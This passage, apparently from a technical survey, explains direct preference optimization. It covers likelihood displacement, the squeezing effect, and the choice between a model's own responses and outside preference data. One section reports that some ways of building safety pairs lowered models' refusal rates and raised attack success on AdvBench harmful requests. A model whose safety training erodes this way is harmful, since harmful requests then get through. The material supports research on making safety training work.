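Razin and colleagues showed that this can go badly wrong even with one prompt and one-token responses. (A token is the unit of text a model predicts at each step, often a word or part of one.) They trained three models to prefer one reply over another when asked whether they agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose the most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability of variants such as lower-case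 "yes" rose, which is harmless.

Their explanation is geometric. A model scores each token by taking the dot product of the token's vector with a hidden vector that represents the text so far. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, so whatever the two tokens have in common cancels out. For example, let "No" be $(2,1)$, "Never" $(2,-1)$ and "Yes" $(-2,2)$, where the first number represents negation. If "No" is chosen and "Never" rejected, the difference is $(0,2)$, which contains no negation. Adding it to the hidden vector raises the score of "No" by 2 and lowers that of "Never" by 2, but raises that of "Yes" by 4, so after enough steps "Yes" overtakes "No".

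For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the chosen and rejected responses. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. They ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's score, the more its chosen responses fell, and in the low-scoring groups they rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. Because CHES uses the target model's own hidden vectors, the same pair can be safe for one model and harmful for another.

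Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training instead lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop, and raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term to the loss did.

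The models in this experiment wrote all the responses themselves and likelihood displacement still occurred, so on-policy data does not prevent it. Training on human-labelled responses from a range of other models caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals. The problem seems to have been that the two responses in each pair were too similar, regardless of who wrote them.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, had seen a similar difference between datasets. When they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm data, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely. When they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. They suspected that this was because UltraFeedback pairs responses from models of different ability,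 such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so the two responses differ more in meaning. The larger model may also have contributed, since they changed the model and the dataset at the same time. More contrast within a pair is not always better, because the model may learn a difference in style instead of quality.

Later work gives mixed evidence on how much displacement matters. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that earlier studies found DPO tends to hurt performance in mathematics and reasoning, where a correct response has few good substitutes. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) introduces a loss that consistently reduces displacement, but it largely matches DPO on benchmarks, with slight gains in coding and losses in science and technical subjects. Developers should therefore track the chosen response's log-probability as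 a warning sign, and sample answers to check whether a drop did any harm.

Adding an SFT term is the simplest way to keep the probability of the chosen response from falling. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which used one, the implicit reward of chosen responses stayed between −0.07 and 0.05 while that of rejected responses fell to −14.2, so almost all of the margin came from the drop in the rejected responses. The study did not test whether the chosen responses would have fallen without the SFT term.

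### The squeezing effect

According to *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024), when training lowers the probability of a rejected response, much of the lost probability goes to whatever was already most likely under the model. The paper calls this the squeezing effect and reports that it is strongest when the rejected response was unlikely to begin with.

It follows from the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. Suppose a gradient step of size $\eta$ pushes down the log-probability of a rejected response $l$. The scores change by

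$$\Delta s_l = -\eta(1-p_l), \qquad \Delta s_i = \eta\,p_i \quad \text{for every other response } i,$$

where $p_i$ is the current probability of response $i$. The other responses all gain, but in proportion to how likely they already are. The table shows what one step with $\eta=1$ does to a model that has four possible responses.

| Response | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
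|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9000 | 0.954 | 0.884 |
| B | 0.0800 | 0.037 | 0.094 |
| C | 0.0199 | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| D | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |

Pushing down A, the model's usual answer, makes the alternatives more likely. Pushing down D has almost no direct effect, because D had hardly any probability to lose, but it raises A's score so much that B and C lose more than half of their probability. If the developer wants B, a pair that rejects D makes B less likely. Pushing down D also takes a much bigger step than pushing down A. Machine teaching defines difficulty as the squared size of the gradient, and by that definition D is more than 100 times as difficult as A (measured on the scores).

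DPO's equal starting weights don't protect against this. DPO also pushes up the probability of the chosen response, and its updates change parameters that all responses share, so the effect in a real model is less clear-cut than in the table.

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 pairs from public datasets and tracked the log-probabilities of various other responses, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected ones. During DPO, all the responses they tracked became less likely, though the gap between chosen and rejected kept growing. Meanwhile, the total log-probability of the most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, a bigger gain than the chosen response made during SFT. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability may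 explain why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after preference training.

Their remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This teaches the model to give bad answers, but it also means that the rejected responses DPO makes less likely are ones the model might give. Before DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model to an ordinary one in 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred it in 69% and Claude in 60%. After six passes, these figures fell to 67% and 54%.

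On-policy data should weaken the effect for the same reason. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that rejected responses sampled from the target model are more likely to lie where the model is already confident. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses whose loss is already small but whose gradient can remain large. Changing the optimizer can also help. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply, and reports that training that favours flatter regions reduces it.

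Removing the downward push altogether would probably be a mistake. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that the push worked against the intended behaviour early in training but later helped on prompts unlike the training data. It may be part of the reason DPO generalizes better than SFT.

### Corrections to answers the model never gives

Even if training eliminated response D with no side effects, only one reply in 10,000 would change. The bullet-point model gives the rejected sentence about once in $10^{39}$ replies, so eliminating it would make no visible difference. A rejected response that the model wrote itself is usually an error it will make again, so correcting it helps more.

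The same problem arises within a single response, because a model writes one token at a time and each token depends on the ones before it. The chosen sky answer can teach the model what should follow "The sky is blue because", but this helps only when the model writes that opening. If it starts 99.9% of its replies with a heading instead, even perfect training on the rest of the answer would improve only 0.1% of them. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes how often a model reaches a useful partial answer from how well it continues from there. Training on another model's text may improve the continuation without making the opening more common.

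Tajwar and colleagues tested when this mismatch matters by rewarding models for the length of their responses. Reinforcement learning did better with fresher samples when the goal was to be as short as possible, which the initial model rarely was. Freshness made little difference when the goal was the average length in the dataset. When the goal was far from the model's usual behaviour, DPO clearly beat SFT on the chosen responses, and DPO on fresh samples did best of all. DPO and SFT were about equal when the goal was close.

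In another version of the task, Tajwar and colleagues greatly shortened 95% of the responses in the preference data, so that most were unlike what the initial model tended to write. DPO on this fixed data still moved the model towards short responses, and much more effectively than SFT. Length is a simple property that all responses share, so what the model learned from unlikely responses could carry over to likely ones. This may not happen as easily when the data teaches a particular fact or a step in a proof.

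### What outside data can supply

On-policy data is also limited, because a model cannot learn to prefer a good answer it never samples. Suppose a developer draws eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts. If the model answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts, about 80 prompts will have at least one correct response. If it does so once in a million, there will probably be none, and every pair will compare two wrong answers. Similarly, in the theory from Kim and colleagues, fresh sampling improves coverage each round only if the first batch is large enough, on the order of $C$, to contain some information about the ideal policy.

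Outside data can fill that gap. Zhao and colleagues call this "effective support expansion", meaning that the data helps the model reliably produce useful behaviour that it rarely produced before, whereas on-policy data improves behaviour it already produces reliably. A stronger model or a person can supply the correct answer that the target model gives once in a million attempts. However, training on text from other sources can also make a model forget other things.

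Kim and colleagues also proved that carefully designed outside data can remove the dependence on coverage. Half of each batch comes from the current model and half from a fixed distribution, which the developer works out before training so that its responses vary in every direction the features can distinguish. In their linear setting, two rounds are enough, however poor the initial model's coverage is. The design is far from practical for a language model because it requires knowing the features and solving an optimization problem for every prompt. Kim and colleagues did not test it in their main experiments.

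## Choosing between the model's own responses and another model's

A published preference dataset is free, but its responses come from other models. The target model's own responses need labelling, and they become out of date as the model changes. The model's own responses work much better in some experiments, while outside responses work better in others. How good the target model already is compared with the outside source explains much of the disagreement.

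### What public datasets contain

UltraFeedback, which supplied the pairs for several experiments described above, contains responses from 17 models. Each prompt has responses from four of them, rated by GPT-4. The usual next step, as Lambert describes in *Preference Data*, is to pair the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. The two responses in a pair therefore come from different models, and neither comes from the target model if it was released after the dataset.

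Other collections mix their sources differently. Chatbot Arena has responses from 20 models, while BeaverTails, a safety dataset, has responses from just one (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *More is Less*). In Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, GPT-4 wrote every chosen response and a 13-billion-parameter Llama model wrote every rejected one, so a model could learn to tell chosen from rejected responses by style alone.

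Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, audited five public collections: UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, ORPO, Code-Preference-Pairs and TuluDPO, the preference data from Tulu 3. They scored both responses in every pair with a separate reward model. Its ranking matched the labelled order for only 70–80% of pairs in four of the collections. The match was closer for the code pairs, perhaps because errors in code are easier to recognize. Some of the mismatches are presumably the reward model's mistakes, although a second reward model led to similar conclusions. In HelpSteer, the two responses often had nearly equal scores, so many of its pairs may be of little use for training.

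They then trained eight models on each of the five collections with the same settings and averaged their scores on 14 benchmarks. TuluDPO was the best collection for every model, so part of a dataset's quality does not depend on the target model. The effects of the other collections varied more between models. ORPO raised the average of an 8B Llama model from 50.1 to 52.1 but lowered that of SmolLM-3-3B from 46.6 to 45.7. Code-Preference-Pairs lowered the Llama model's score on ARC-C, a test of science questions, by ten points but hardly changed the score of a 7B Qwen model that had gone through the same SFT.

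Djuhera and colleagues also built a mixture from all five collections. They kept pairs that had a well-written prompt and a preference order that the reward model confirmed. This first version did worse than TuluDPO on code and instruction following, so they added back some examples of mathematics, code, reasoning and information seeking. The final mixture was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and beat it on all eight models.

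### Seven ways to build safety pairs

The audit compared public collections only with one another, while Wang and colleagues compared outside responses with the target model's own. They applied the same SFT, which included 50,000 safety examples, to six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Then they ran DPO on pairs built in seven ways from the same 10,000 prompts.

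In the safety test, each model received 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a set of prompts for testing whether a model will comply with them. GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. A cruder check counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. The table averages the results over the six models.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Successful attacks, GPT-4o judge | Successful attacks, keyword check |
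|---|---|---|---|
| Target model's best | Target model's worst | 14% | 54% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 22% | 36% |
| Human-preferred, from the dataset | The dataset's other response | 26% | 74% |
| Best from a pool of six small models | Worst from the same pool | 28% | 63% |
| GPT-4o's | Target model's | 54% | 77% |
| A larger open model's | Target model's | 55% | 85% |
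| Human-preferred, from the dataset | Target model's | 57% | 86% |

A reward model picked the best and worst responses. By GPT-4o's ratings, each of the six models was safest when trained only on its own responses. The advantage over using the pool of 11 models is less certain, because it was only two or three points for some models, which is within the noise of a 100-prompt test, and on the keyword check the pool did as well or better for every model.

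The three kinds of pair that combined an outside response with one of the target model's own did much worse than the rest. Mixing the two sources within a pair seems to be the cause. Off-policy text alone cannot explain the result, because the dataset's original pairs contain no responses from the target model and led to less than half as many successful attacks as the mixed pairs. The strength of the outside model was not the main problem either, since it made little difference whether the chosen response came from GPT-4o or from the dataset.

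Labelling may also have contributed, because the three mixed designs automatically labelled the outside response as chosen, without using a reward model to check whether it was safer. The target models had already been through safety training, so some of their rejected responses were probably proper refusals, which DPO then made less likely. A fairer test would use a reward model to rank the two responses in each mixed pair.

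The choice hardly changed average scores on five general benchmarks, which varied by no more than about two percentage points for each model. These tests are mainly multiple-choice, so they barely measure the quality of the answers a model writes. Some individual scores varied more. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 37% after training on GPT-4o's responses paired with its own, 43% after training on its own responses alone, and 47% after training on the original dataset.

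### A shortcut that ends training early

When Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o's responses as chosen and the target model's own as rejected, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. When both responses came from the target model, the loss stayed fairly high and declined slowly. The first run would look better in the training log.

Such quick success can be bad, because a pair's weight in training shrinks as the model learns it. At a loss of 0.01, the weight is only about 0.01. If the same feature of style distinguishes GPT-4o's text from the target model's in every pair, the model can lower all the losses just by learning that feature. Training then nearly stops, even if the model has learned nothing about safety.

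Wang and colleagues tested for such a shortcut with a linear classifier, which sorts examples by a weighted sum of their features. They trained it to tell chosen responses from rejected ones and looked at how well it could do so:

- For GPT-4o's responses against the target model's, almost all the chosen responses scored near 1 and the rejected ones near 0, with hardly any overlap.
- For pairs of the target model's own responses, the scores overlapped much more.

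They then plotted the classifier's loss against the attack rate for every model and dataset. The safest models came from data that the classifier could separate moderately well. When it could separate the responses almost perfectly, the target model probably learned the shortcut. When it could hardly separate them at all, the labels may have been too noisy for the model to learn much from. This is a correlation across datasets that also differ in other ways, but the test takes very little compute and a developer can run it before training.

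Wang and colleagues did not identify the shortcut, and removing the obvious candidates one at a time did not stop the model from using it. They tested pairs that combined human-preferred responses with the target model's own, where the attack rate was 51%. Matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses changed the rate to 49%. Cleaning up formatting differences, such as list markers and stray "User:" labels, raised it to 60%. Keeping only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%.

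Mixed pairs have another peculiarity. At the start of DPO, all pairs have equal weight, so the average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

If the rejected responses are random samples from the target model, the second average is zero, because it equals $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ and the probabilities always sum to one. Only the chosen responses then contribute to the average gradient, so training begins as plain imitation of the outside source.

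Pan and colleagues proved that this remains approximately true throughout training if $\beta$ is small and the developer keeps replacing the rejected responses with fresh samples. In their experiment with UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6%, and SFT on the chosen responses alone reached 35.8%. With a smaller dataset, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%. A developer who pairs a stronger model's answers with the target model's own may therefore gain little over SFT. If the rejected responses stay fixed, training soon moves away from imitation, but the model can learn to distinguish the two sources.

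### When outside responses win

The safety results favour the target model's own responses. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues described earlier, however, these were the better choice for Llama-3 but not for Zephyr. Both kinds of data used the same prompts and the same automatic judge, PairRM, and the outside pairs came from UltraFeedback. After the first round of DPO, Sun and colleagues ran a second round with each kind of data. The table shows length-controlled win rates for five of the starting points.

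| Starting model | Before the round | After outside pairs | After own pairs | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 0.62 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 0.40 |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round of outside pairs | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 0.66 |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round of own pairs | 13.7% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 0.58 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 0.23 |

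Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own responses, but Zephyr, after one round of training on outside responses, gained far more from its own. The order made a big difference. Zephyr reached 33.3% when it trained on outside pairs first and its own second, but only 22.2% in the reverse order.

Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model rarely writes answers the judge prefers, so comparing its own answers teaches it little. It needs diverse responses that show it what good and bad answers look like. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, the model already writes good answers some of the time, and high-quality responses help more than diverse ones.

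To check that diversity and quality mattered, and not just which model wrote the responses, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less diverse. In the first round, these raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as its own responses did and much less than UltraFeedback's 12.7. After a round on UltraFeedback, the same Llama responses added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback data and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses. So how much the same outside data helped depended on the state of the model being trained. The second-round advantage of Zephyr's own responses over Llama's disappears in the uncorrected win rates, which were 36.9% and 37.0% respectively.

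### The boundary test

The boundary score in the table is a way to find out which stage a model is in without training it:

1. For each prompt, sample two responses from the target model and take two from the outside dataset.
2. Have the judge compare each of the model's responses with each outside response, which gives four comparisons per prompt.
3. Calculate the share of all comparisons that the model's responses win.
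4. If the share is below one half, train on the outside pairs. Otherwise, train on the model's own.

(A caption in the paper defines the score as the outside responses' share, but the algorithm and the results fit the definition given here.)

The theory behind it imagines an ideal writer $\pi_G$ whose probabilities match the judge's preferences:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2 \mid x)\big).$$

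The developer wants the source closer to this ideal, and can estimate closeness by how often a source's probabilities rank two responses in the same order as the judge. Sun and colleagues assume that each source assigns higher probability to its own responses than to the other source's. The target model's probabilities then always rank its own response first, which matches the judge's order exactly when the judge prefers that response.

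The test therefore measures only which responses the judge prefers. It does not measure diversity, which a model in the first stage needs according to the two-stage account, so a large set of nearly identical good answers would pass. The result depends on the dataset and the judge as well as the model, so the same model can be in one stage for one dataset and in the other stage for another.

Still, when Sun and colleagues tried DPO from 15 starting points across five models, the test predicted the better data for 14 of them. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, where the score was 0.58 but outside pairs still helped more. This is weaker evidence than 14 out of 15 would normally be, because the starting points for each model are related and some of the differences are tiny (Pythia-6.9B's win rate never reached 3%).

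Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, found a similar pattern in a much larger set of runs. They trained 225 models with each of four algorithms, including DPO, starting from an 8B Llama model and a 7B Mistral model. One of their datasets, Magpie-Air, contains responses from a stronger model than either of these, and most algorithms did best on the dataset's responses. UltraFeedback's responses were much worse than the starting models' own, and there most algorithms did best after replacing them with fresh samples from the starting model. (The paper calls these samples "off-policy" and the dataset's responses "offline", so its terms need translating.)

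Which responses work better also depends on $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Matrenok and colleagues tested their own algorithm on Magpie-Air and found that the starting model's responses worked better at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0.003$, which lets the model drift much further, the stronger model's responses gave the best results of all. They warn that such a weak penalty suits narrow tasks and would probably not give stable results in large training pipelines meant to improve many abilities at once.

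### Changing only the writer

In most of these comparisons, the outside and on-policy datasets differ in more than the source of their responses. *CroCo* holds the rest of the pipeline fixed. For each prompt, a model writes 64 responses and a reward model scores them. The top-scoring response is chosen, and the one whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the mean is rejected. The paper trains EuroLLM-9B on its own responses in one set of runs and on responses from aya-3B in another.

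In joint training on seven languages, DPO on EuroLLM's own responses raised its benchmark scores by an average of 0.4 points, compared with 0.2 points for DPO on aya-3B's responses. Training on its own responses gave better results in five languages and worse results in Danish and Italian. The paper attributes the gap to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality, but aya-3B is a much weaker model, scoring 48.4 on the Danish tests to EuroLLM's 65.0. Because the gap is so small, the experiment is at most weak evidence that a model learns better from its own text when quality is equal.

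The source of the responses mattered far more for SFT than for DPO. SFT on EuroLLM's own top-scoring responses left its average score unchanged, while SFT on aya's top-scoring responses lowered it by 6.8 points. Text from a weaker model seems to do much less harm in DPO, presumably because DPO raises the probability of the chosen response only relative to another response from the same source.

On-policy data also does not have to be regenerated throughout training. On the Danish tasks, DPO on a fixed set of EuroLLM's own responses raised the score by about 0.6 points, while sampling and scoring new responses during training left it within 0.2 points of where it started. This comparison covers only one method and one language, and the fixed set had the advantage of 64 responses per prompt instead of 16. Still, it suggests that a developer can get most of the benefit by sampling from the target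 model once per round.

### Learning from the difference between two weak models

If DPO depends on the contrast within a pair, neither response has to be better than what the target model can write. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that a model can improve by learning the difference, or delta, between a weak response and an even weaker one.

The simplest experiment used the number of bold section headings in an answer as a stand-in for quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. After SFT on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. After DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. It wrote 1.1 after DPO with the labels reversed, and 6.1 after DPO with three headings in both responses.

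The model had thus learned to use more headings rather than to use exactly three. A preference pair shows which direction to change in, but not how far. A model can therefore surpass its training examples, but it can also overdo a trait that was meant to increase only slightly.

A theorem by Pan and colleagues helps to explain the force of small differences. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss satisfies

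$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Suppose the chosen source writes a response twice as often as the rejected source. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula multiplies the odds of that response by $2^{10}=1{,}024$, compared with one that both sources write equally often. The formula depends only on this ratio and not on the quality of either source, so a stylistic shortcut gets the same boost as a real improvement with the same ratio. For a response that neither source writes, such as one with 81 headings, the ratio is undefined, and the result depends on how the model generalizes.

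Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on a full training recipe. The Tulu 3 preference data contains responses from strong models to 271,000 prompts, which GPT-4o rated at a cost of about $10,000. They kept the prompts and the 8B starting model but took every chosen response from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct and every rejected one from the 1.5B version, so the pairs needed no ratings. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. When GPT-4o rated the new pairs afterwards, it scored the larger model's response higher in 80.5% of them. The same two Qwen models also matched the original preference data for OLMo-2-7B, with an average of 55.0 compared with 54.8.

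One of the "weak" models, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, was about as good as the starting model on average but much better on the MATH benchmark, where it scored 63.1 to the starting model's 31.2. Some of the improvement may therefore be ordinary learning from a better teacher. The result for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is harder to explain this way. That model scored 75.7, slightly below the starting model's 76.0, but training the starting model to prefer its responses to those of a 1B Llama model raised the starting model's score to 81.5.

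In the strictest test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with its own responses as chosen and a 3B Llama model's as rejected, so it never saw a chosen response better than it could write. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. The average fell to 63.2 when the labels were reversed, and to 62.7 when the model was instead trained with SFT on its own responses. The effect is in the expected direction but much smaller than in the Tulu experiment.

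### Why two bad teachers can help

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression. In their setting, a model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between it and the correct direction. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of that angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Preferring the better teacher's labels moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions. However bad both teachers are, that difference has a component of size $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$ pointing the right way. The student can improve if

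$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s,$$

where $s$ measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular and $s$ is close to zero.

For example, if the teachers have cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 and the student has 0.8, the left side is 0.072, and the student can improve as long as $s$ is below 0.09. For a student at 0.95, the limit drops to about 0.02, so a stronger student can still learn from weak teachers, but only if $s$ is smaller. Language models that learned from much the same text may well share mistakes, which would make $s$ larger than the theory predicts. Training also has to stop before the student starts to fit the teachers' errors.

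### How good the chosen response has to be

Pan and colleagues used the same 8B starting model as the Tulu experiment and came to what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen response matters most. They scored the responses to each prompt with a reward model and built datasets that varied the chosen response's quality and the gap within the pair separately:

- With the gap held roughly constant, better chosen responses raised the length-controlled win rate by 8.7 points for large gaps and 7.1 for small ones.
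- With identical chosen responses, a wider gap raised it by only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in another.

The two studies agree about the gap more than it seems. Geng and colleagues paired seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 combinations. Performance improved as the gap widened to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. If the gaps in Pan and colleagues' datasets were already past that point, widening them further would not have helped.

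The two studies also agree that the chosen response can be too poor. The Tulu starting model gained 2.1 points when the 1.5B Qwen model wrote the chosen responses and the 0.5B model the rejected ones, compared with 6.2 points when the 3B model wrote the chosen responses and the 1.5B model the rejected ones. The 1.5B model was the only source of chosen responses well below the starting model's level, and its pairs helped less than the gap between chosen and rejected responses would predict. This suggests that chosen responses need to be at least roughly as good as the target model's own. Many UltraFeedback responses are worse than that for recent models. When Matrenok and colleagues ran SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen responses, the same 8B starting model's length-controlled win rate fell from 18.1% to 9.8%. Pan and colleagues' lower-quality datasets were therefore probably below the target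 model's level too, where quality should matter according to both studies.

Researchers still disagree about whether quality above the floor helps. Geng and colleagues found that further improvements added little, but they measured an average over 11 benchmarks. Pan and colleagues found the largest effects on AlpacaEval 2, and a gain of eight points on that benchmark alone would raise an 11-benchmark average by only 0.7 points. On the other tests they report, better chosen responses typically added one to three points. A developer who cares about how people or judges rate open-ended answers has more reason to pay for excellent chosen responses than one who cares about test scores.

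Training on very strong responses can harm a model. The Tulu model got worse when trained on pairs with the 72B Qwen model's response as chosen and the 14B or 32B model's as rejected. Both responses became less likely during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this likelihood displacement is especially damaging when even the rejected response is much better than anything the model being trained writes.

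### A decision rule and its costs

The evidence supports a rule that starts from the boundary test:

1. Run the test on about 500 prompts, with the judge that will label the training data. The standard error is then at most about 0.02.
2. If the target model's responses clearly win, sample several per prompt and build pairs from the better and worse ones.
3. If they clearly lose, train on outside pairs first. Both responses should come from outside, and the chosen one should be at least as good as what the target model writes. Repeat the test afterwards.
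4. If the result is close to one half, try both kinds of data on a small scale, since this is where the test failed for Zephyr.
5. For safety training, lean towards the model's own responses as long as it refuses harmful requests some of the time. If it never does, it needs outside or rewritten responses.
6. Do not automatically label a stronger model's response as chosen and the target model's as rejected. If a dataset does combine sources in this way, check the order with a reward model and run the linear-separability test before training.

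A compromise that takes fewer resources is to add a small amount of on-policy data to an outside dataset. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% of pairs with rejected responses from the target model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. When the chosen responses were poor, it rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Using 20% made no further difference in either case.

The cost of on-policy data depends mostly on who labels it, because each new version of the model writes new responses that need new labels. Human labeling is slow and expensive. Lambert describes a smaller contract that costs about $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. Much of the early data may be unusable, and in the last weeks the team may still be collecting comparisons of responses from a model it no longer trusts. Four rounds at that rate would cost about $2 million and take nearly half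 a year. Four rounds of GPT-4o ratings at Tulu 3's price would cost about $40,000, and labeling with an existing reward model requires only computing time.

The boundary test can also show when extra labelling isn't worthwhile. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3 reached a final win rate of 44.5% when trained on its own responses in both rounds, and 40.6% when trained on public pairs in the first round and its own responses in the second. Labelling its responses for the extra round therefore gained about four points. For Zephyr, the same extra labelling lowered the final win rate from 33.3% to 19.2%.

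## Finding and removing pairs that are too hard for the model

Even a well-chosen source contains pairs that do the target model no good. Developers usually look for wrong labels and assume that every correctly labelled pair helps. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute that assumption. They argue that some correct pairs are too hard for a given model, that training on these pairs makes the model worse, and that larger models can cope with more of them. Their method, Selective DPO, removes the hardest pairs before training. (Other studies favour hard pairs, among them *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), and Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, call the findings contradictory.)

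### Two measures of difficulty

The first measure is the *learned step*, the point in training after which the model reliably ranks a pair correctly. If $z_t$ is the pair's implicit reward margin after $t$ steps, then

$$\mathrm{LS} = \min\{\,s : z_t > 0.4 \ \text{ for all } t > s\,\}.$$

A margin of 0.4 means the model's implicit rewards give the labelled order a probability of 60%. To reach that margin with $\beta=0.01$, the value in the main experiments, the log-probability of the chosen response has to rise by 40 relative to that of the rejected one. Gao and colleagues measured the learned step only on pairs outside the training data, so it does not depend on when the model saw a pair.

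One study followed 300 UltraFeedback pairs through 40 DPO runs, training each of four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on ten different samples of the training data. The pairs' learned steps ranged from 1 to 948. The models learned the pairs in much the same order in every run, regardless of the random seed or training sample.

Calculating the learned step means testing every pair after every update, which is far too slow for a whole dataset. The cheaper measure is *validation loss*, the DPO loss on a pair under a scoring model that trained on other pairs:

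$$\mathrm{VL} = -\log\sigma(\hat z),$$

where $\hat z$ is the pair's implicit reward margin under the scoring model.

The scoring model starts as a copy of the target model and is then trained with DPO on half of the data. Before that training, its loss is 0.693 on every pair. A lower loss on a pair afterwards means that what the model learned from other pairs carries over to it. A higher loss means the model's implicit rewards now rank the rejected response above the chosen one.

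The two measures rank pairs almost identically, with correlations of about 0.92 to 0.93 for the four models. Simpler measures were poor substitutes because response lengths, and the gaps between the responses' scores from a reward model or GPT-4, hardly differed between easy and hard pairs.

### Selective DPO and its cost

The method has five steps:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves.
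2. Train a separate copy of the target model on each half with DPO. These are the scoring models.
3. Calculate each scoring model's loss on the half it has not seen.
4. Repeat with two new random splits, so that every pair has three losses, and average them.
5. Keep the pairs with the lowest average loss and train a fresh copy of the target model on them, from easy to hard.

Gao and colleagues kept 50% of UltraFeedback. In the last step, shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as ordering them.

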